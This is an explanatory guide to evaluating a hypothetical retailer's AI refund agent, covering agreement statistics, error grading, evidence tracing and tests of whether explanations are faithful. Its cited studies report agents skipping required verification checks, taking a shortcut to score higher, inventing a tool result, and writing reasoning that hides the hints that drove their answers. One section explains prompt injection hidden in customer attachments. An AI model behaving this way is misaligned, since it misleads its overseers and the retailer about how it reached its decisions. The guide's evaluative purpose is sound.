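Two human decisions per case are expensive. A cheaper plan is to have one employee decide each case and send the panel only those on which the agent disagreed, since at least one of the two must be wrong in each of them. This plan can raise the agent's score but never lower it. Every disagreement starts as an error for the agent and becomes a success if the panel sides with it. Cases on which the agent and the employee agreed stay successes even if both were wrong, because nobody looks at them again.

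Laboratories that evaluate medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such tests, rejects it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect test agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Rechecking the nine disagreements with a more reliable method shows that the new test was right in eight of them, which appears to raise its score to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people, so the new test was right about only 212 of the 220, or 96.4%. The FDA notes that settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would also have improved the score.

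Unanimous verdicts were wrong more often in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data. Several automated readers judged the agents' reports and all agreed on 34 of 60 decisions. Those verdicts matched the majority of human experts 88% of the time, so about one in eight was wrong by the experts' standard.

The agent and the staff at a refunds desk are also likely to make the same errors, because they read the same records. If the retailer chooses the cheaper plan, it should therefore give the panel a random sample of agreements, mixed with the disagreements so that members cannot tell which is which.

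Suppose the agent and one employee agree on 180 of 200 requests, or 90%. The panel sides with the agent in eight of the 20 disagreements, which would raise the agent's score to 94%. The panel also rechecks 60 of the 180 agreements and finds that both were wrong in four, which suggests that about 12 of the 180 are wrong. The corrected estimate is 180 − 12 + 8 = 176 of 200, or 88%, which is below the original 90%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the 94% could not have been too low, because it counted every agreement as correct.

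Sampling also keeps the panel's work manageable. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows how to calculate accuracy and its uncertainty from such a sample. In its made-up example of 3,000 cases, rechecking 800 spread over the agreements and disagreements gave as precise an estimate as rechecking about 1,450 chosen at random.

Once the panel has finished, the retailer should publish the original comparison unchanged, with the panel's findings beside it. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, describes what an investigation of the disagreements found but does not recalculate the test's performance.

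### The refund agent's score on 600 requests

The hypothetical retailer has the resources to use the better plan for 600 requests. Two employees decide each request independently, and a panel resolves any disagreements. The table compares these reference decisions with the agent's recommendations.

| Reference decision | Agent pays | Agent refuses | Agent refers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 402 | 6 | 12 | 420 |
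| Refuse | 6 | 108 | 6 | 120 |
| Refer | 4 | 2 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 412 | 116 | 72 | 600 |

The agent matches the reference decision in 402 + 108 + 54 = 564 of the 600 cases, an agreement rate of 94%. Even an agent that paid every request without reading it would score 70%, because 420 of the 600 customers should be paid.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for such easy matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

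Chance agreement is how often the agent would match the reference decision if it paid, refused and referred as often as it does now, but assigned those answers to cases at random. The agent pays 68.7% of requests and the reference decision is to pay in 70%, so the two would agree on paying by chance in 0.687 × 0.70, or 48.1%, of cases. The same calculation gives 3.9% for refusing and 1.2% for referring, for a total of 53.1%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the agent achieved, which is (0.94 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or 0.87. The agent that always pays would have a kappa of zero.

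Kappa still gives every mismatch the same weight, whether the agent recommended paying a fraudster or referring an easy case to a colleague, so the retailer has to count the agent's serious errors separately. The agent made ten of these by recommending payment for six requests it should have refused and four it should have referred. The error rate calculated from these ten depends on which question the retailer wants to answer.

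| Question | Figure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent match the reference decision? | 564 of 600 | 94% |
| How much better is it than chance? | Cohen's kappa | 0.87 |
| How many requests would lead to a wrong payment? | 10 of 600 | 1.7% |
| How many requests that should not be paid get past the agent? | 10 of 180 | 5.6% |
| If the agent recommends paying, how likely is it to be wrong? | 10 of 412 | 2.4% |

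The 1.7% is the figure to use for a budget. At 400 requests a week, it means about seven wrong payments, or a loss of up to about $1,300. It also exceeds the retailer's 1% target, even before anyone calculates confidence limits.

The 5.6% is a better guide to how well the agent resists bad claims, because it doesn't depend on how many of them arrive. If word spread among dishonest customers and the share of requests that should not be paid doubled from 30% to 60%, the same agent would make wrong payments on about 3.3% of all requests. It would still pay 5.6% of the bad claims, provided the new ones were no harder to spot than the old ones.

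A high agreement rate can hide poor detection of rare failures. In *BIABench*, the model judge and the expert agreed on 97% of the 221 most critical items, but the judge caught only four of the eight items the expert had failed. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time. Kappa was 0.52, which did indicate a problem, but reporting that the judge missed four of eight failures is easier to understand and harder to overlook. The FDA likewise discourages using overall agreement or kappa alone to describe a test's performance.

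### Grading errors before seeing the results

The agent's 36 mismatches differ widely in how much harm they would do. The retailer can grade each one by what would have happened if someone had followed the recommendation.

| Grade | Error | Consequence | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Paying when it should refuse or refer | The retailer seldom recovers the money | 10 |
| Moderate | Refusing when it should pay or refer | The customer has to complain to get the money | 8 |
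| Minor | Referring when it should pay or refuse | The customer waits and staff do extra work | 18 |

The retailer should write down the grades and the acceptable rate for each before anyone sees the results. If it thinks a wrong payment of $5 hardly matters, it has to say so then. Once the results are in, every wrong payment comes with details that make it look excusable, such as a convincing photograph, and a manager who wants the project to succeed will be tempted to move it down a grade.

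Verily, a health technology company, set such limits for an assistant that talks to patients about their symptoms and recommends urgent care, a routine appointment or self-care. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed version on 772 synthetic cases. Panels of five physicians reviewed the cases independently, without seeing the assistant's answers, and their most common answer became the reference decision.

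The limits depended on the direction of the error. The assistant was allowed to underestimate fewer than 5% of urgent cases and fewer than 15% of routine ones, but could overestimate up to 30% of the cases that weren't urgent. It met the limit for overestimates, at 11.0%, but failed both limits for underestimates, at 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of routine ones. Together, these figures imply that it matched the physicians in about 84% of cases, but that overall rate doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates.

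Verily also decided beforehand that tied physician votes would generally go to the more urgent category. This rule makes underestimates of urgency easier to detect, but it misses some overestimates. The retailer could similarly treat a case as one to refer if the panel cannot choose between paying and refusing, so that paying a doubtful claim counts as a serious error. Verily's error rates may not apply to real patients, because the cases were synthetic and many were urgent, but the retailer could still use the same procedure.

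### Scoring referrals

An agent that referred all 600 requests to staff would make no serious errors, but it would leave them with as much work as before. A less extreme agent might refer every case that looks at all difficult, which would lower its error rate but also make it less useful. The retailer therefore has to count unnecessary referrals as errors, as well as failures to refer.

The invented agent referred 54 of the 60 cases that needed a person. It missed the other six and recommended paying four of them, which are already counted among the ten serious errors. It also referred 18 of the 540 cases it should have decided itself, or 3.3%. At 400 requests a week, that would be about 12 needless referrals a week. Overall, it decided 528 of the 600 cases, or 88%.

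Some evaluations leave out the cases that a system declines to decide. If the retailer left out its 72 referrals, the agreement rate would rise from 94% to 96.6%, although the agent would be no better. The rate would rise further if the agent declined more of the hard cases. The FDA warns that discarding unclear test results is likely to bias the estimates, and suggests calculating the scores twice, counting the unclear results once as positive and once as negative.

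Another option is to report referrals separately and check whether they were necessary. *BIABench* leaves abstentions out of its agreement rate but reports that the model judge abstained on 20% of items and the expert on 15%. The expert could decide 63% of the items on which the judge abstained, so most of the judge's abstentions were avoidable. By the same check, 18 of the refund agent's 72 referrals (25%) were unnecessary.

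The retailer's plan should therefore set a minimum share of cases that the agent must decide, alongside the limit on serious errors. Otherwise the supplier can lower a high error rate just by making the agent refer more cases.

### When experts disagree

The retailer can measure disagreement by having several employees decide the same requests independently and calculating the share of pairs who disagree. If two employees would approve a request and one would refuse it, two of the three pairs disagree. Averaging this share over many requests shows how consistent the staff are.

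*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines physicians' judgments of AI answers to medical questions. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement.

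Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that reviewers would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would not have removed most of the disagreement. Still, a retailer can add a missing photograph or clarify a rule fairly cheaply, and it makes sense to do so before paying for more reviewers.

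Experts disagree with each other, which limits what an agent's rate of agreement with one of them can show. Suppose two experts each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90.5% of cases. An agent that never made a mistake would agree with either expert on only 95% of cases, while an agent that copied all of one expert's mistakes would score 100% against that expert. A score of 94% against a single employee could therefore come from an almost perfect agent or from a mediocre one that makes many of the same mistakes as the employee.

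*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with clinicians on the same cases. The agent, built by the health care company AnsibleHealth, sorts patients' home readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. The company ran it on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Six clinicians graded the same readings, with three grading each one, and none saw the agent's answers or each other's.

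On average, two clinicians gave the same grade 59.7% of the time, and the agent matched a clinician 62.1% of the time. When clinicians graded the same reading again, they gave the same grade as before only about 76% of the time. The agent matched the majority grade in 69.4% of the cases that had one, which would look like failure if the clinicians' grades were always correct.

The researchers also took each clinician in turn and compared that clinician and the agent with the other two clinicians, using only the readings on which those two agreed. This is fairer than comparing everyone with the majority, because a clinician's own vote helps form the majority. By this measure, the agent caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24, with some readings counted more than once.

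This does not show that the agent has better judgement. The clinicians typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a prepared summary, while the agent spent about a minute and a half searching the patient's records. The agent also declared emergencies more readily. It declared 56 in the cases with a majority grade, and the majority agreed with only 23.

The study's recheck of disagreements was one-sided. Two physicians, who could see the agent's reasoning, re-examined the 17 readings whose urgency the agent had rated furthest above the majority's rating. They concluded together that none of these alarms was clearly unwarranted. No physician rechecked the 38 readings that the agent had rated less urgent than the majority did, or the 324 on which they agreed, so the recheck could only help the agent's reputation.

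Whether to compare an agent with people or with perfection depends on why experts disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes criteria with one right answer, such as whether a medical note kept an instruction about emergency care, from those on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough. It also describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. As a result, the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist's judgement was the reference.

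Some questions at the refunds desk have one right answer, such as whether a request arrived within 30 days of delivery. The retailer should count any wrong answer from the agent as an error, even if staff make the same mistake. Whether a scuffed shoe counts as damaged is a matter of judgement. In such cases, the retailer can check whether the agent disagrees with experienced staff more often than they disagree with one another.

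Serious errors need both comparisons. The retailer can't expect an agent never to pay an invalid request when its own staff sometimes do, so it should measure how many of the 180 invalid requests its staff would have paid under ordinary working conditions. But matching the staff's error rate is not enough. Employees' mistakes tend to vary, while an agent may make the same mistake every time it receives a certain kind of request, and a customer who discovers this can exploit it until someone notices.

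## Checking that the evidence supports the recommendation

The invented retailer's agent matched the reference decision on 564 of 600 requests, but some of those matches may have been luck. For example, it refused the shoes without opening the delivery record. Suppose it also recommended paying every claim for a lost parcel without opening the courier's record. It would be right whenever the customer was honest, so its score would look good until dishonest customers learned that it didn't check. Reviewers therefore trace even correct recommendations back to the underlying records.

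### Right answers that skipped the checks

Schabert and Peters measured this problem with tasks from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a set of synthetic business procedures with simulated tools. In one procedure, an agent vets a company before doing business with it, checking its registration, licences, tax identity and owners, and looking for people under sanctions. The agent then approves the company or passes the case to a person. Because there are only two possible answers, a model can often be right without looking anything up.

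Four open-weight models each worked through 90 of these cases in two ways. In the first, the model received the whole procedure at once and carried it out alone. In the second, a server gave the model one step at a time and released the next only after the model had reported a result. Software logged every tool call, so the researchers could see when a model had reached a correct answer but skipped the procedure.

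| Model | Correct answers, whole procedure | Of these, skipped the checks | Correct answers, step by step | Of these, skipped the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

Schabert and Peters describe the skipped cases as answers reached without running any of the prescribed verification tools. But their measure includes every run that called fewer than half of the expected tools, so some of these answers may rest on one or two real checks. An ordinary accuracy score would still have counted all of them as full successes.

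Delivering a procedure one step at a time reduced the number of correct answers from 259 to 178. But correct answers reached with fewer than half the checks fell from 112 to three, so those with at least half the checks done rose from 147 to 175. Across 12 procedures, the share of trials with a correct but unchecked answer fell from 2.1–4.5%, depending on the model, to 0.2% or 0.3%. This method cost two to three times as much. It also made results worse where a procedure branches and the model needs to look ahead. On a video classification task, the share of trials that were both correct and checked fell by about 22 percentage points.

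When the researchers rewrote the procedures with explicit requirements, thresholds and tool names, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%. But the share of its correct answers reached by skipping the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. The retailer should therefore recheck the tool logs after improving its agent's prompt, even if accuracy has gone up.

An agent can score higher by taking a shortcut, as happened in a warehouse package task that the researchers left out of the main results. The simulated barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek V3.2 had the whole procedure, it ignored the tool, read the barcode result from a column in the input data, and scored 57%. It scored only 45% when it followed the steps and used the tool's results.

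The study has several limits. The tools returned prepared results, without the delays and failures of real systems. The researchers used logs from the step-by-step runs to correct faulty procedures, then reported results on the same tasks, which may have favoured the step-by-step method. Some of the improvement was built into the design, since the server withheld each step until the model had reported on the previous one. The measure compares only the names of the tools, so an agent that looked up the wrong company would pass. Step-by-step delivery also made GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 slightly worse if a run must call every expected tool to count as following the procedure. The retailer can't assume that its own agent skips checks at these rates, but it can run the same comparison on its own logs.

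### Six checks, in order

A reviewer at the refunds desk can ask six questions about each piece of evidence. The quickest come first, so that the reviewer doesn't study the wording of a note before finding out that it belongs to another customer.

| | Question | Where the reviewer looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the cited source exist? | The copy saved in the case record |
| 2 | Is it the right record, version and date? | Order and tracking numbers, times, policy version |
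| 3 | Does it say what the agent claims? | The exact passage or field |
| 4 | Did the agent leave out contrary evidence? | Other records the agent opened or could have opened |
| 5 | Did the agent obtain it through the required step? | The tool log |
| 6 | Could an outsider have written it to steer the agent? | Who is able to write in that source |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports a claim. An agent that gets its records from tools has less opportunity to invent a source, but it can still invent what a tool returned. When a tool for rating users' trustworthiness failed in a test by Nandi and colleagues, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up a score between 0 and 100. The log would show a call to the tool whether or not the agent made up the value, so the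 reviewer has to find the value itself in the saved result.

Good tool design can prevent many wrong-record errors. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents on a utility company's billing line. Once callers have proved who they are, the tools use the verified account and ignore any account number the model supplies. The retailer's courier tool could likewise take the tracking number directly from the order. The reviewer would still have to check dates, because even the right parcel's record may have changed since the agent read it.

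For the third question, the reviewer splits the agent's explanation into single statements and compares each with its source. For example, "Delayed at depot" does not support a claim that a package is lost, and a refund of $140 needs an order line for $140. In the customer service simulations by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 reported the data from its tools faithfully in 97% of retail runs, but Mistral Large 3 did so in 59%. Mistral Large 3's mistakes in the airline runs included arithmetic errors in refund calculations and invented flight details.

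Checking the agent's citations cannot reveal contrary evidence that the agent left out. Suppose the agent correctly quotes a courier's note that a parcel went missing on Monday, but omits a delivery scan from Wednesday. Every statement would have a source, but the recommendation would still be wrong. For each type of case, the retailer can list the records that would change the decision, such as later scans, signatures and earlier refunds. The reviewer then opens those records whether or not the agent mentioned them.

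The tool log shows what the agent did to get its evidence, and the retailer's policy determines which steps it had to take. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a short routine for checking an agent's statement that it has verified something. The reviewer finds the tool call that would support the statement and checks that it returned relevant data and that the data support the claim. The reviewer also counts the sources the agent opened, because cross-checking requires more than one. These checks don't prove that the evidence influenced the agent's choice, which requires a different kind of test.

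### Evidence that an outsider could have written

A refund agent reads a lot of material from customers who want a refund, including their messages, photographs and attached documents. Customers may also be able to type delivery instructions that later appear in the courier's record, where they look like the courier's own words.

This material can mislead the agent with false information, such as a forged email from the courier. It can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called prompt injection. For example, small print on an attachment might tell the agent that a manager has already approved the payment. Prompt injection can work because a language model receives instructions and evidence as text in the same input and does not always distinguish between them.

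The reviewer notes who could have written or altered each piece of evidence. For a lost-parcel claim, the retailer can require at least one record that the customer could not have written or altered, such as a depot scan. A damage claim usually depends on the customer's own photograph, so the same rule would block almost every honest claim. The reviewer can instead check whether the photograph shows the product in the order and whether the same image appears in an earlier claim. The retailer can also set a lower payment limit for damage claims.

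*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that even a genuine source may not be enough to justify a planned action. It suggests checking the source's date and authority, among other things. A courier's automatic message that a parcel is late might justify asking the customer to wait two more days, but not paying out $180.

Staff will learn little about deliberate deception from live cases in the trial, because customers don't yet know an agent is reading their messages and have no reason to tailor them to it. Staff therefore have to construct test cases with forged notes and hidden instructions.

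### A courier's note for the wrong parcel

In one of the six requests that the invented agent wrongly recommended paying, a customer said her headphones had never arrived. The agent recommended refunding $120 because "the courier confirmed that the parcel was lost", and cited a note in the courier's system.

The reviewer opens the case record and finds the saved note, so the source exists. The note fails the second check because it is the wrong record. It reads "Lost in transit, depot search completed", which sounds like proof, but its tracking number ends in 4471 and the headphones travelled under a number ending in 4417.

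The reviewer then looks for the cause and the right answer. According to the tool log, the agent searched the courier's system by the customer's name, found records for two parcels and used the first. That record was for a lamp the customer had also ordered that week, which the courier lost. The agent never opened the record for the headphones, which shows that they were delivered and includes the customer's signature.

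| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The courier lost the headphones |
| Source cited | Courier note, tracking number ending 4471 |
| First failed check | Wrong record: the order's tracking number ends 4417 |
| Correct record | Delivered, with the customer's signature |
| Cause | Searched by name and used the first of two results |
| Result | Should refuse; serious error |
| Follow-up | Find other cases in which the agent searched by name |

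The engineers could not tell what to repair from "wrong evidence" alone. Once they know the cause, they can make a simple change so that the tool searches by tracking number. The follow-up is just as useful, because the agent may have made the same search for other customers who had only one parcel. Those recommendations would have been correct, so comparing them with the reference decisions would not have revealed the problem.

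If the courier had lost the headphones as well, the recommendation to pay would have been correct. The reviewer would still record the failed check, but would change the result to "correct decision, unsupported". The retailer should count such cases separately from serious errors, since no money would have been wrongly paid, and should not include them in the 94%.

### How often citations fail to support the text

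Most measurements of unsupported citations come from systems that answer questions or write research reports. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called SourceCheckup. An AI system answers a medical question and gives web addresses as sources. SourceCheckup splits the answer into single medical statements and downloads the pages. A second model then judges whether the sources support each statement and gives a reason.

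The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge whether sources supported the statements citing them, and GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The preprint found that a version of GPT-4 with web search cited real web addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. This measure is strict, because a single unsupported statement fails even a long answer.

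Newer systems do better on some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which between 78% and 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system. On another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Accuracy also varies with the type of source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* checked whether references were real and accurate. In one test of GPT-5, about 62% of references to journal articles were fully correct, compared with only 36% of references to books.

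These rates are hard to compare because they depend on who or what does the checking. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated checkers on the same AI-written answers. The most lenient found about 3% of the citations unsupported and the strictest about 18%. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were good. But among the three that give numerical scores, when one flagged a citation, another also flagged it only 27% to 30% of the time.

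Human judgements are not always a reliable standard either. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports on subjects in which they had published. The experts knew their full payment depended on passing hidden tests, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The retailer can expect better results from its reviewers, because a reviewer at the refunds desk usually has to read one short record, while checking a claim about a scientific field can require reading several papers. It should still measure how often its reviewers agree, as it does for refund decisions.

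### What to trace in every case and what to sample

Tracing evidence takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took 10 to 30 minutes per medical review in one set and 15 to 60 in another. Refund records are much shorter, but if each refund recommendation contains five factual claims and a reviewer needs two minutes to trace each one, tracing all 3,000 claims in the 600 cases would take 100 hours.

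The retailer can save most of that time by concentrating on the claims that lead to payments. In each of the 412 cases in which the agent recommended paying, the reviewer traces the one claim that the payment depends on, such as the loss of the parcel or the damage to the coat. Tracing these 412 claims takes about 14 hours. The reviewer then traces a random sample of 300 of the remaining claims, which takes another ten hours. If all 300 are sound, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the remaining claims are wrong. It should still trace every claim for high-value refunds and new case classes.

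Showing interactive evidence beside an agent's answer also saves reviewers time. *HANSEL* (2026) compared how people checked a web agent's answers with and without such evidence. Those who had it finished 23 of 46 correct checks without leaving the screen, compared with 2 of 42 for those who didn't, and they were faster. The comparison covers only correct checks, so it doesn't show whether the display led some people to accept wrong answers more quickly. Reviewers who see only the evidence selected for the screen may also miss what the agent left out, so the full case record should be one click away.

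Ordinary programs can take over the exact comparisons, such as confirming that a cited record exists, that its tracking number matches the order, that its date is right and that the log contains the required tool call. A few lines of code would have caught that the courier's note was for the wrong parcel. A language model that judges whether a source supports a claim would probably have passed the note, because it does report a lost parcel.

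Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. Goo and colleagues tested their checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled. A small specialised model accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but caught 92% of the unsupported ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. At these rates, the small model would flag 27 of them along with 95 good citations, and miss the other 23. GPT-4o would flag 46 along with 513 good ones, so people would have to check more than half of the citations.

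The difference is mainly one of strictness, as the checkers that gave scores were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. The retailer can therefore choose how strict its checker should be. Goo and colleagues use a method called conformal prediction for this. If reviewers have collected n unsupported citations and the retailer will accept missing a share α of such citations, the method arranges their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

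k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

If the collection has 99 unsupported citations and the accepted miss rate is 10%, the checker flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score in the collection. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, provided it resembles the ones in the collection. If staff fill the collection with obvious fakes, the cutoff will be too low and subtle errors will get through. The method also doesn't limit how many good citations reviewers will have to look at.

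Reviewers also need to trace a random sample of the citations that the checker passed, for the same reason that the panel rechecks agreements. Cao and colleagues examined 131 airline runs in which their automated judge had found a breach behind an apparent success, and confirmed the breach in about 94% to 95% of them. This result shows that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't show how many breaches the judge missed.

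## Testing whether the agent's explanation is true

Tracing the evidence shows whether the records support a recommendation, but not whether they led the agent to make it. For example, the fictional retailer's agent cited the 30-day limit when it refused an angry customer, but it refused because of the customer's tone.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

An "explanation" can be a justification, a record or a causal account. A justification gives reasons why the recommendation is right. A record lists what the agent did, such as which files it opened. A causal account states what made the agent choose this recommendation over another. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that language models usually explain why an answer is correct, which may not be why they gave it.

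A single sentence can appear to justify an agent's decision, report its steps, and explain what caused the decision. For example, an agent might write, "I opened the delivery record and refused because the request came 45 days after delivery." A reviewer can check the justification against the policy and the delivery record, and the steps against the tool log. But these checks don't show what caused the refusal, because the agent might have written the same sentence if it had refused because of the customer's tone. To test the cause, the reviewer has to change the case and run the agent again.

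The true cause of a refusal matters even when the refusal is correct, because it affects how the agent will handle other requests. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the way the model reached its decision.

### Planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text appears to explain what caused the answer. Researchers test whether it does by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

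Anthropic published an influential test of this kind in April 2025. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, with six types of hint about the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more honest. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often invented justifications for those answers, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026).

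Young repeated the main test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

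DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model may have changed. The choice of judge matters, since a second method put the average for all 12 models at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a refund agent will leave something out.

The differences between hints are more useful to the retailer. When a hint influenced their answer, models acknowledged it 79.4% of the time if it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% if it was an expert's opinion, and 35.5% if it was a statement that they had given the same answer before. Refund files contain similar cues, such as a colleague's remark that a claim looks fine or a note that the agent paid this customer last time.

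In a rough keyword count, the hint also appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Reviewers who see only the agent's final explanation may therefore miss something that appears only in its reasoning. The retailer should save the reasoning too, if its supplier provides it, and search it for factors that the explanation omits.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. It argues that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, and that those steps may still be the ones that produced the answer. Exame reports that for some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it doesn't help the reviewer much. An angry message might lead an agent to doubt the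 customer's story and therefore refuse. The doubt would be a real step in its reasoning, but the reviewer would still not know that the angry tone caused it.

A newer model's reasoning can reveal less about its behavior than its predecessor's did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which another model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change had influenced its answer. The reader generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence, and some of it was almost empty. On one set of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers to those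 questions mentioned the change more often than Sol's did.

A model whose reasoning is harder to read may still behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But in November, OpenAI predicted in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent, although it based this on two indirect measures that it called imperfect. The retailer therefore needs a test that works even if the agent writes no reasoning.

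### Changing the fact that the agent cites

In the changed-fact test, a reviewer copies a saved case, changes the fact that the explanation relies on, and runs the agent again. The agent must start in a new session, or its earlier answer may influence the new one. If the explanation is true, the recommendation should change.

Suppose the agent attributed 40 of its 116 refusals to lateness. The reviewer changes each delivery date so that the request falls within the 30-day limit, and leaves the rest of the file alone. The agent now pays 28 of the requests but still refuses 12. Lateness did not decide those 12, since the agent refuses them even when they are on time.

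Before looking for another cause, the reviewer should run the changed files several more times to rule out chance. If lateness decided all 40 cases, but the agent randomly refuses any on-time request 20% of the time, a single run would leave about eight requests refused, and most of the 12 refusals could be noise. Such an agent would refuse the same request five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so if a request is refused in all five extra runs, something in the file is almost certainly responsible.

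The reviewer should also rerun the 40 original files unchanged. If the agent pays four of them this time, the new dates account for only about 24 of the 28 payments, and the agent is also inconsistent.

For the requests that the agent keeps refusing, the reviewer next checks whether the edit missed a mention of the date, which may also appear in the customer's message or the order history. If the message still says the shoes came "last month", the agent may be refusing because the file contains contradictory dates.

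The reviewer then looks for another valid reason to refuse. If the policy excludes the product from returns, for example, the request would fail even if it were on time, so the refusal was right but the explanation was incomplete. If there is no such reason, the reviewer looks for what the remaining cases have in common, such as angry messages or several earlier refunds, and changes that next. If the agent pays once the reviewer has made an angry message polite, the tone was why it had still refused.

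The reviewer should move the delivery to ten days before the request, which is well inside the limit, because a model's answers can be unstable near the point where they switch. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had a model predict people's incomes under 50 different wordings of the same instructions. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow region around that point. Dates 29 and 31 days before the request can serve as a separate test of whether the agent applies the limit exactly.

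The retailer should apply the test to payments too, because all its serious errors are wrong payments. If the agent says it paid because the courier lost the parcel, the reviewer can replace the courier's entry with one showing a signed delivery. If the agent still pays, it would have made a serious error on the altered file, even though its original recommendation was correct.

### Changing a fact that should not matter

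The second half of the test is to change something irrelevant, such as the customer's name or tone, and check that the recommendation stays the same. This can reveal influences that the agent never mentions.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations of seven models that made decisions on job candidates, loans and university admissions. Another language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and, for each factor, wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. The researchers looked for factors that shifted decisions but that the deciding model cited as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

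In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. This is similar to the refund agent's problem with angry messages.

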